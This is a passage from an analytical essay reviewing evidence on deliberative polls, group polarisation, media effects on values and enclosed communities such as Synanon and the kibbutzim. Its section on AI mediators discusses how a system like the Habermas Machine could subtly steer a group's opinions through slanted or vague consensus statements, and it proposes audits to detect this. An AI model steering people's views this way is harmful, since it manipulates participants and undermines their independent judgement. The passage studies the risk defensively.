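A small-group experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each camp also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that this happened even with anonymous opinions, so the participants were not just trying to look agreeable to one another.

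Like-minded groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned after discussion, which psychologists call group polarisation. There are two common explanations. If Ana discusses privacy with five other people who prize it, she will hear several new arguments for privacy and hardly any against. She may also take a slightly stronger position than the others to win their approval. Both processes could operate in a deliberation environment whose residents chose their own company.

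The Colorado experiment differed from America in One Room in several ways. Its groups were like-minded, and they had no vetted booklet, expert panels or moderator to supply the missing arguments. They also tried to reach a joint decision, which the Dallas groups never did. Sunstein (2000), who did much to draw attention to group polarisation, had already noted that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarise. He attributed this to their distinctive setting, especially the material on each issue. But comparing the two events can't show which of these differences explains their different results.

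In *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) report an experiment in Finland that tested how moderation and rules affect discussion among like-minded people. They recruited 187 Finnish speakers with clear views on the status of Swedish, a minority language in Finland that pupils have to study. They put supporters of Swedish in groups with other supporters, and critics with other critics. Half the participants, chosen at random, had an active moderator and rules about justifying claims, listening and staying open to other views. The rest talked freely, with a moderator present who did not intervene. Everyone received the same neutral information and talked for two hours.

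On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores are more favourable to Swedish, supporters moved up by 0.37 after free discussion and critics moved down by 0.25. With rules and a moderator, supporters hardly moved and critics moved up by 0.32. In both camps, the difference between the two kinds of discussion was only just statistically significant. The free discussion groups also had the booklet of balanced information, so the booklet alone did not prevent polarisation. The rules and the moderator apparently did, although the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

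The two kinds of discussion differed by only about half a point out of 14, far less than the shifts in Dallas. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same pattern in discussions about a linguistic minority, but its design is so similar that it probably describes the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The mix of views in a group also matters. In an earlier Finnish experiment on immigration, every group had a moderator and rules, but some groups were like-minded and others mixed. Opponents of immigration became 1.8 points more tolerant, again out of 14, when half their group disagreed with them, and 0.7 points more tolerant in like-minded groups. Opponents who only filled in the surveys also became 0.5 points more tolerant, so the like-minded discussions may have done very little, but they didn't make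 people more hostile. Good rules can apparently prevent polarisation in a like-minded group, but including people who disagree increases tolerance more than rules alone do.

### Conformity and dominance across many polls

One successful weekend could be a fluke. Luskin, Sood and colleagues ran a broader test in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examining 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601, and looked for three ways in which talking might distort opinions.

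They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. Let m₁ be a group's average before the discussion and m₂ its average afterwards. The three measures are:

- homogenisation, the fall in the standard deviation of opinions within the group
- polarisation, (m₂ − m₁) × S, where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below
- domination, (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is 1 if the group's more advantaged members (men, or people with more education or income) started above the group's average and −1 if they started below

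A group that moved from 0.60 to 0.65 would score 0.05 for polarisation because it moved towards the nearer extreme. If the men in the group had started at 0.70, the group would also score 0.05 for domination by men.

All three scores were close to zero, whereas they should be well above it if conformity and social pressure drove the discussions. Opinions within groups became slightly more alike (0.013). Groups moved slightly towards the middle, with an average polarisation of −0.022, and only 45 per cent of cases polarised. Groups moved away from the initial views of advantaged members a little more often than towards them. The average participant moved by about 0.2 on each issue, a fifth of the scale, so a refusal to change their minds doesn't explain the near-zero scores.

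Luskin and colleagues credit three features of deliberative polls: the lack of any joint decision, the ban on shows of hands, and random selection followed by random assignment to groups. These explanations are plausible, but comparing the polls can't test them because all the polls share these features. The researchers acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on individual features. Fishkin is one of the paper's authors, so a similar analysis by outsiders would be useful.

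The three measures also can't detect a bias that affects every group. If a slanted booklet pushed all 372 groups towards the same conclusion, some would move towards the nearer extreme and others away from it, so the average could still be near zero. The results are therefore good evidence that participants don't usually pressure one another into distorted views, but hardly any evidence about whether the organisers bias the discussion.

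### An AI mediator

Trained moderators are expensive, which limits how many people can deliberate. By 2021, Fishkin and colleagues were describing an automated moderator that could run many small video discussions at once. An AI that manages a discussion has some influence over who speaks and for how long, but much less influence overall than an AI that writes the group's conclusion.

The first large test of the second kind was the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes a private opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these rankings, as in an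 election, to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it in response.

The research involved 5,734 people, and Tessler and colleagues replicated their main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample. When participants compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants assigned the role, so the result doesn't show the AI would outperform a professional. Participants' views often moved closer together. An analysis of the wording suggested that successful statements respected the majority's position while including dissenting views.

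It is hard to say whether this convergence is a success. Members may have discovered that they already agreed. But the system picks statements by how much it predicts people will like them, and a vague statement may please everyone by leaving out the hardest part of the question. If Ana's group splits over whether hospitals may share records without consent, "patients' privacy deserves strong protection" could win easily without resolving the disagreement. The system also gives the group a joint position to accept, which deliberative polls avoid doing.

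Participants' impression that the statements were unbiased is weak evidence that they were. In Teng and colleagues' experiment in Hong Kong, a chatbot with a neutral tone still shifted people's moral judgements. More recent work on the danger of steering is largely theoretical. In the model presented in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a slight slant in how an AI presents each post moved a whole population's opinions by several times the size of the slant. A mediator is in an even stronger position to steer opinion than the AI in that model, since every member of the group reads the same draft. However, the model assumes the slant and doesn't show that any existing mediator has one.

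Outsiders could check an AI system for steering more easily than a human moderator, because the opinions it receives and the statements it writes are both recorded. An auditor could give the same opinions to several AI systems and see whether one always leans the same way. The auditor could also swap the sizes of the majority and the minority and see whether the statement changes to match. A deliberation environment could require such tests before each discussion, but they would not catch a bias that all the systems had learned from similar training.

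### Moral arguments and meat

Deliberative polls are about policy, but the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer studied what students ate to find out whether moral reflection changes how people live. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant.

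Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of about $5 or more that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity.

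This is better evidence of value change than most experiments on persuasion and feeds provide, because the students acted on what they had studied without knowing that anyone would look at their lunch. It is still ambiguous, because a student who already cared about animals may have stopped buying chicken after learning how farms keep them, which is a change in beliefs rather than values. Others may have copied their classmates. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell which part of the teaching had caused the change.

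In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read a different article and discussed it, and half of them also watched a video with footage of factory farms. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers obtained, but stayed constant among 226 students who had not been taught about meat ethics. The video made no detectable difference, so the effect apparently didn't depend on shocking pictures.

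Such effects can last. In 2023, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante reported that three years after students at another college heard a talk about meat's effects on health and the climate, they were still eating less meat than students who had heard a different talk. But even a lifetime of reflection may change behaviour little. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors of ethics were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Residents of a deliberation environment might likewise improve their arguments without changing their habits.

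The students also had less freedom than participants in a deliberative poll, since their teachers chose readings that argued for one side. The experiments show that a moral argument can change behaviour after an hour's discussion, but not that the argument was correct or that students would have reached the same conclusion from a balanced booklet. A teacher with the opposite view might have persuaded them of it.

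### Who controls the forum

Shapiro thinks determined and wealthy groups can hijack deliberative institutions because these institutions seek agreement. In an argument, each side tries to win and the audience can judge, but a rule requiring agreement gives power to whoever can hold out longest. One stubborn juror with time to spare can wear down eleven who want to go home, and the verdict will look like a consensus. Small parties in coalition governments have the same advantage.

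Politicians can ignore a forum that only advises, but a forum that makes decisions gives people who would rather bargain than deliberate a reason to take it over. Shapiro observes that the British House of Lords deliberated best after it lost most of its power in 1911. He would rather have two strong parties compete in public over what they will do in government. His position is a defence of the open world and resembles Dai's argument that competition keeps people reasonable.

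Participants in a deliberative poll make no joint decision, so nobody can win concessions by withholding agreement. Random selection also makes it hard for a lobby to know in advance whom to influence, and Luskin and colleagues found that advantaged members did not generally get their way. But a lobby can still try to influence the people who choose the topic, write the booklet and invite the experts. In Dallas, the topics came largely from a survey of what the public wanted the candidates to discuss, and people with opposing views checked the material, but these safeguards work only as long as the organisers want them to.

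The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had more at stake, because President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". It brought together 150 people, chosen by lot, over several months from October 2019. Its organisers and experts worked closely with the members on the wording of the measures, which led critics to ask whose proposals they were. Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, found in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) that the organisers' contribution was significant but left the members free to choose. The members showed some independence when they voted down a proposal for a 28-hour working week.

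The convention ran into the other half of the dilemma, because people who had not been through the discussions had no particular reason to accept the results. Giraudet and colleagues found that the process produced a consensus among the members but no significant support among the wider public. The government and parliament later weakened or dropped many of the proposals. A deliberation environment for a few hundred residents would have the same problem. The residents might sincerely endorse what they had come to value, while everyone outside saw only the opinion of a small group and its advisers.

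A long reflection would give governments and companies a much stronger reason to influence the booklet. Meeting in private, as some constitutional conventions have done, would keep lobbyists away from the members, but also exclude critics who might notice that the organisers had taken sides.

### After people go home

The participants in America in One Room went back to their usual friends and news during a bitter election campaign. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports another survey of them and the control group ten months after the weekend. It combines each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

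| Subject | Before the weekend | Straight after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

Participants had lost about 70 per cent of their shift on immigration and more than 80 per cent of their shifts on the economy and foreign policy. The remaining shifts were no longer distinguishable from the changes in the control group. The new warmth between the parties had also largely faded.

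The effect of AI persuasion faded at a similar rate in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. How long a shift in opinion lasts therefore doesn't show whether it came from balanced discussion or from a one-sided argument.

The endorsement test doesn't settle the matter either. A Republican who had come to favour admitting more refugees would probably have said on the last day in Dallas that the weekend had improved their judgement, but might have said the following summer that they had been carried away. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the first opinion is the better guide for policy, because people still remembered the arguments on both sides, whereas later they forget them and hear one-sided news. A sceptic could reply that the later opinion had withstood ten months of ordinary life. If the first opinion is the better one, the open world undid most of the improvement in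 less than a year.

Shortly before the 2020 election, a year after the weekend, however, 59.5 per cent of participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent of the control group. Some of this difference existed from the start. Participants had more formal education, and their first scores were about a third of a point more liberal. To allow for this, the researchers used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, given that person's starting views and circumstances. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but those who had started out slightly left of centre chose Biden more often than expected.

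Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more interested in politics. Ten months later, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They were also better at saying which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not been better at this when they left Dallas, so they had probably learned it on their own afterwards. If this explanation is right, the habit of paying attention lasted longer than the opinions. That would help correctability, because people who keep looking for information have more chances to discover a mistake. The voting gap is harder to interpret, since the statistical adjustment may have missed other differences between the two groups.

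None of the polls measured whether anyone's basic values had changed, and the theory behind them implies that values should stay much the same. Luskin and colleagues define the opinion a person would hold after full consideration as the one that best fits that person's values and interests. On this view, a Republican who changes sides on refugees may value safety and kindness exactly as much as before and only have a better idea of which policy serves them. Deliberation of this kind might help people act on their values without corrupting those values. But it is little guide to how people would reconsider the values themselves, which the longer proposals require.

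A setting that lasted for years could test that, and it might stop opinions from slipping back, partly by separating people from the friends, habits and news that the Dallas participants returned to. Residents would then depend much more on the company and information the organisers chose for them, and a mistake in that choice could affect them for years instead of a weekend.

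## Historical evidence on rapid change and on enclosed groups

Experiments seldom follow people for more than a year, so the only evidence about effects over decades comes from history. The most careful studies of the open world concern television and radio, which reached some places long before others. The evidence on protected settings comes from communities and assemblies that closed themselves off to live or think differently. None of these people dealt with AI, and hardly any of the evidence comes from random assignment.

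### Cable television in Indian villages

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that exposes some people to an influence and leaves similar people without it. In *The Power of TV* (2009), the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used the spread of cable television through rural India as a natural experiment. They had survey answers from 2,700 households in 180 villages, covering 2001 to 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages during the second or third year. Jensen and Oster compared the changes in women's answers in those villages with the changes elsewhere.

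After cable television arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported more influence over household decisions, had fewer pregnancies, and sent more of their young daughters to school. In a 2007 draft, Jensen and Oster estimated that cable removed 45 to 70 per cent of the difference between rural and urban areas within two years.

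Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and got most of the same results. However, they found no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. They also found that the original paper had misdescribed one of the six questions about wife-beating. The interviewers were supposed to ask about a wife whose family had failed to provide the expected jewellery or money, but because of a dowry murder then in the news, they asked about a wife who misused household money. Cable had a stronger effect on answers to this question than to any other. Without it, the effect on attitudes to violence was smaller and only marginally significant. Cable also had no effect on the share of women who rejected beating in every situation.

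The economist Berk Özler, in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, criticised an earlier version of this reanalysis for "data mining", because critics who try enough variations will eventually find one that makes any result insignificant. Özler quotes Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of constructing the index made their result insignificant. The direction of their finding is therefore fairly secure, but its size is not. Only 21 villages got cable during the survey, and significant effects in small samples tend to be exaggerated. Women may also have learned from television which answer an educated interviewer would approve of.

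### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

Brazil has a longer record. One network, Rede Globo, made nearly all the country's evening soap operas, or novelas, and its signal spread gradually from the mid-1960s. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared places that had the signal with places that did not yet. Families on screen were much smaller than viewers' families. In 115 novelas, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one. At 1970 birth rates, the average Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children.

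*Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes a published paper's finding that the arrival of the television network Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points. That is 5 per cent of the average, or about 95 babies a year per thousand women instead of 100. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. Globo accounted for about 7 per cent of the fall in Brazilian fertility.

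Globo is unlikely to have expanded first into places where families were already shrinking, because governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours. In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues also found that births fell only after the signal arrived, and that a signal in a neighbouring area made no difference.

A rival network that showed Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births, which suggests that Globo didn't reduce them just by giving couples something else to do in the evening. Globo's effect was stronger among women close in age to that year's heroines, and parents copied the characters' names. Where people could receive Globo, there was a 33 per cent chance that the twenty most popular baby names included a main character's, compared with 8.5 per cent elsewhere.

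Studies of this kind can still be unreliable. IZA, a German labour economics institute, discusses an American finding about television and teenage births that failed placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. La Ferrara and colleagues ran such tests themselves, but nobody appears to have published an independent reanalysis of their data.

The choice of how many children to have is closer to a person's values than most of what the persuasion experiments measured. But a viewer who saw that women with one child could be happy may have learned what was possible without changing what she wanted from life. The scriptwriters intended to change values. Several had fallen out with the military government and used their plots to promote women's independence and to criticise machismo and religious tradition. They did this through stories, without giving viewers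 reasons they could examine. Whether that corrupted anyone's values depends on whether viewers would have objected if they had understood the writers' aims. La Ferrara and colleagues could not determine this because they had only census and school records.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station founded by their allies, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much the broadcasts added to the killing. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive the station while a similar village behind a ridge could not.

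The measure of violence was the number of people prosecuted in each village, about 509,000 in all. Participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher with each one-standard-deviation increase in radio coverage. On this estimate, the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, 10 per cent of the total. Another station, which did not call for killing, had no such effect. The broadcasts added about 6,000 militia participants in the villages that received them and 16,000 more because those villages influenced their neighbours. As with the indirect effects of feeds, a trial that compared listeners with non-listeners would miss most of this increase.

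Gordon Danning, then at an American free-speech organisation, disputes the figure in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He points out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not who listened. About 34 per cent of households owned a radio in 1991, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of the population had reception. People carried radios to hillside fields or listened in bars. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told everyone what he had heard. Danning also tested the statistical model on villages left out of the calculation and found that adding radio reception did not improve its predictions of prosecutions. Another researcher used the same data for larger districts and found no significant association between reception and the level of killing.

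The political scientist Scott Straus also doubts that the broadcasts started the violence or drew in most of those who took part. Danning reports that most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed had joined because people in their own area recruited them, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) still attributes "some marginal and conditional effects" to radio, including attacks that it instigated around the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 per cent is compatible with that, and with militia members passing on in person what they had heard. The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that radio was one of several causes and not the main one.

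The broadcasts may have increased the killing without changing many people's values. They told listeners that nobody would punish them for murdering Tutsis or taking their property, and that the militias would treat anyone who refused as an enemy. A frightened or greedy man could act on that information with the values he already had. Others may have come to hate their neighbours because the station told them, falsely, that all Tutsis were plotting against them. That would be a clear case of value corruption, but prosecution records don't show whose values had changed.

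### One mechanism, opposite results

In all three cases, a new broadcaster attracted people with entertainment, then showed them how others lived or told them what others would accept, and some of them changed their attitudes or behavior. RTLM, for example, first won its audience with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows. Most readers will welcome the decline in tolerance for wife-beating and be horrified by the rise in mass murder, while opinions about smaller families will vary. In Brazil and Rwanda, the influence seems to have been strongest where people had little schooling, but in India cable had no effect on women who had never been to school.

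The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the same medium in Rwanda with the opposite message. For a year, randomly chosen communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, while others listened to one about health. Paluck reported in 2009 that the reconciliation story changed what listeners thought other people considered normal, for instance about marriage between groups, and made them more willing to cooperate and to disagree openly. It did little to change their personal beliefs. People elsewhere may also have followed a new norm while privately keeping their old values.

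Danning cites a study finding that antisemitic Nazi radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong but reduced them where it had been weak. Propaganda may therefore strengthen values people already hold more than it creates new ones.

All of these broadcasts reached people who had few other sources of information. As Iversen and Palmer-Jones note, estimates of media influence rarely come from places where listeners hear competing messages. Today's internet exposes people to more competing messages than Rwandans heard in 1994, and a closed setting with a single official adviser might resemble Rwanda more than the internet does.

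### Four decades of value surveys

The World Values Survey is the best long record of what people care about, having asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures, collected up to 2022, to test whether countries are growing more alike. It found that values had diverged worldwide but converged within regions.

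Values diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The questions on these values included whether homosexuality, divorce, abortion and euthanasia can be justified, and how important it is for children to be obedient. Wealth does not fully explain the divergence. Between 2000 and 2020, incomes grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Over the same period, teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong.

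Countries can move in the same direction and still grow apart. If acceptance of divorce rises from 3 to 4 out of 10 in one country and from 5 to 8 in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has doubled. This may be why *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, describes a general loosening while Jackson and Medvedev describe divergence.

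National values can also change quickly. In Gallup's polls, 27 per cent of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages in 1996, and about 70 per cent thought so by the early 2020s. Such a shift can happen because individuals change their minds or because young people with different views replace older people who die. Most of the shift on same-sex marriage seems to have come from people changing their minds, but that may be unusual. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined repeated surveys of the same Americans over several years and found that most attitudes looked settled, moving only temporarily around a stable position.

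The endorsement test compares a person's earlier and later selves, so it can't be applied when values change because one generation replaces another. No individual has changed, even though the grandchildren accept what their grandparents would have objected to.

The surveys partly support the case for the open world. After forty years of television, migration and the early internet, values still differ between regions, though neighbouring countries have grown more alike. That variety helps people notice one another's mistakes, and its survival is also some evidence against Hanson's worry that the world has too few separate cultures left for competition to correct them. But the data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show what happens when people in all 76 cultures ask the same few AI systems for advice.

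### Four ways of closing a door

Enclosed groups show what happens when people live or work behind some kind of barrier. The Amish are Christian communities in North America that limit modern technology. The kibbutzim are communes in Israel, and socialist settlers founded the first one around 1910. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787 wrote the United States Constitution in secret. Synanon began in California in 1958 as a treatment programme for drug addicts and became a violent cult.

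| Group | Who decided on entry | What leaving cost | Who controlled information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | Parents by birth, then each young adult and the congregation at baptism | Little formal penalty before baptism, shunning after it | The congregation, through its rules on technology, and parents, who usually end schooling at about 14 |
| Kibbutzim | Members, by vote after a trial period | Most of the property a member had helped to build | Nobody fully, since members read newspapers and served in the army |
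| Philadelphia Convention | State legislatures | Nothing formal | The delegates, who kept their debates secret but could read outside news |
| Synanon | The organisation's staff | At first the members' support, later harassment and even beatings | The founder and other leaders, partly through an internal radio system |

### Communities that chose their own pace

Each Amish congregation, of perhaps 20 to 40 families, has its own rules, including which technologies members may use. Its baptised members reaffirm or revise these rules twice a year before taking communion. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how they ask what a device would do to the community. Around 1910, congregations in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes. Later they allowed shared telephones in small outdoor sheds, so that members could call a doctor without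 spending their evenings on the phone. Many now use power tools that run on batteries or compressed air but still refuse to connect their houses to the electricity grid.

Amish values have remained stable for more than a century, even as many families have moved from farming to small businesses. The population has grown from a few thousand in 1900 to about 400,000, because families are large and roughly 85 per cent or more of the children eventually join the church. The Amish are the best historical evidence that a group can slow technological change without separating completely from the surrounding economy.

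The Amish also show how hard it is to interpret endorsement. Young people choose baptism as adults, often after a few years of looser supervision, so the community asks for their consent. But someone who left school at fourteen, and whose relatives and friends are all Amish, doesn't choose freely between two equally familiar lives. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected in part that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted.

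The kibbutzim were much more open. Members owned property in common, ate together and received roughly equal support whatever work they did. In many kibbutzim, children slept in communal houses instead of with their parents. Equal sharing lasted for decades and then weakened quickly. After the Israeli government raised interest rates in 1985 to stop very high inflation, many kibbutzim couldn't repay their debts. Living standards fell, and skilled members could earn much more elsewhere. By 2010, over 70 per cent of kibbutzim had introduced pay that depended at least partly on each member's job.

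In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky finds that members with more education or skill were more likely to leave, and that kibbutzim in worse financial trouble moved further from equality. Richer and more ideological kibbutzim stayed egalitarian longer. Abramitzky also points to weaker ideology among the founders' children and grandchildren, who were born into equality and hadn't given anything up for it.

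Members' values may not have changed in every case. A member who valued equality as much as ever could have voted for unequal pay to stop the engineers from leaving. Others probably did come to care less about equality. The founders would have rejected the outcome, but many of the later members who voted for it accepted it, so the endorsement test again gives two answers. The kibbutzim did well on correctability because members could debate a failing arrangement and vote to change it. A setting that protected its residents from all financial pressure might have preserved the founders' ideal, or it might have hidden the ideal's drawbacks for another fifty years.

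### A convention behind closed windows

Fifty-five delegates attended the Philadelphia Convention at some point between May and September 1787. They posted guards, kept the windows shut in the summer heat and promised to keep the debates secret. Their rules also let them reopen questions they had already voted on. James Madison, a leading delegate, later defended the secrecy, arguing that people who take a position in public feel obliged to stick to it, while delegates meeting in private could change their minds when they heard a better argument. Thomas Jefferson, who was in Paris, called the secrecy an "abominable" precedent.

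The privacy helped delegates compromise, but some compromises sacrificed people who were not there. Nearly half of the delegates owned slaves, and no enslaved person took part. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population towards a state's seats in Congress and required the return of people who escaped. It also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule before then. These restrictions were lock-in on a small scale and ended on a fixed date, unlike the provision that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

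The delegates changed their opinions about institutions during four months in Philadelphia, as participants in deliberative polls do about policy, but there is little sign that they changed what they cared about. The convention is more useful as evidence of how a closed group can remain answerable to people outside it. Congress had asked the delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and they replaced the Articles instead. However, they then had to publish the new constitution, and conventions in at least nine states had to approve it after public argument. Critics in those conventions demanded a list of protected rights, which became the Bill of Rights in 1791. Public review corrected that omission but did not remove the clauses on slavery, because most of the people who could review them accepted or tolerated slavery.

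### How Synanon turned on its members

Charles Dederich, a former alcoholic, founded Synanon as a community where addicts could help one another stay off drugs. It banned drugs and violence. Its central practice was the Game, a group session in which members attacked one another's faults and excuses as harshly as they liked. Many early members and outside visitors thought it saved lives. In principle the Game opened criticism to everyone, and the designer of a deliberation environment might include something like it to expose bad reasoning.

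Over the next two decades, the rules changed step by step. Synanon at first expected addicts to recover and leave, but Dederich later taught that they could stay well only by remaining for life. People who had never been addicts also moved in. In the 1970s, the leaders had members shave their heads, pressed men to have vasectomies and pregnant women to have abortions, and told married couples to separate and take new partners. The leaders also gave up the ban on violence. Members beat people they regarded as enemies, including a former resident. In 1978, two members put a rattlesnake in the letterbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a case against the group. He survived the bite, and in 1980 Dederich and the two men pleaded no contest to charges over the attack. Synanon closed in 1991.

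Someone who joined Synanon in 1960 to stop taking heroin would almost certainly have refused if the staff had told them what life there would be like in 1977. But the demands came gradually, each a modest step from the last, and members who had already given up their homes, jobs and outside friends had a great deal to lose by objecting. The Game did not prevent this, because criticism of Dederich was much less effective than members' criticism of one another, and the sessions taught people to distrust their own reasons for resisting. Synanon is the clearest of these cases of value corruption, though some members may have complied out of fear and kept their old values.

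### Who is left to ask

Leaving is the most obvious protection against a setting that goes wrong, but it can make things worse for those who stay. Suppose that 60 members of a community of 100 approve of its leader and 40 don't. If half of the critics leave, approval rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The leader can point to growing support, and the remaining critics have fewer allies. At Synanon, each new demand drove out some of the people most likely to oppose the next one.

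Leaving a group protects those who remain only if the people who leave can tell outsiders what they saw and the outsiders have the power to act. In Philadelphia, two of New York's three delegates walked out in July because they opposed a strong national government. Their departure left the state unable to vote, but they were free to speak outside, and they argued publicly against the Constitution before New York ratified it. Former members also helped expose Synanon, along with Morantz and a small local newspaper, the *Point Reyes Light*.

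The same sorting makes these groups hard to compare with ordinary life. The founders of the kibbutzim were already committed to equality, and many of Synanon's first members were desperate for help, so neither group resembles a random sample. Current members can't speak for those who left, and former members may have had worse experiences than most. A fair test would follow everyone who joined and similar people who never did, but no such records exist for most historical communities.

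Some groups also last long enough for scholars to study, while others vanish within a few years. The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2000) compared 200 American communes, most of them founded in the nineteenth century, and found that at every age, religious communes were more likely than secular ones to survive. A sample of only surviving communities would therefore include too many religious ones like the Amish. Nor does survival prove that a group's values are sound. A commune may break up because its members have discovered that its founding idea was wrong, and a good process of reflection should allow that.

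None of the four groups was trying to do what Christiano or MacAskill propose. The Amish, the kibbutz founders and Synanon's leaders began with convictions and built a way of life around them, while the Philadelphia delegates had a practical task and one summer to finish it. All four also relied partly on outsiders for protection. American courts let the Amish keep their schools, Israeli banks and the government helped reschedule the kibbutzim's debts, and the police arrested Synanon members for violent attacks. A small deliberation environment could rely on outsiders in the same way. A long reflection that included all of humanity would have no outside courts or newspapers, and its critics would have nowhere else to live.
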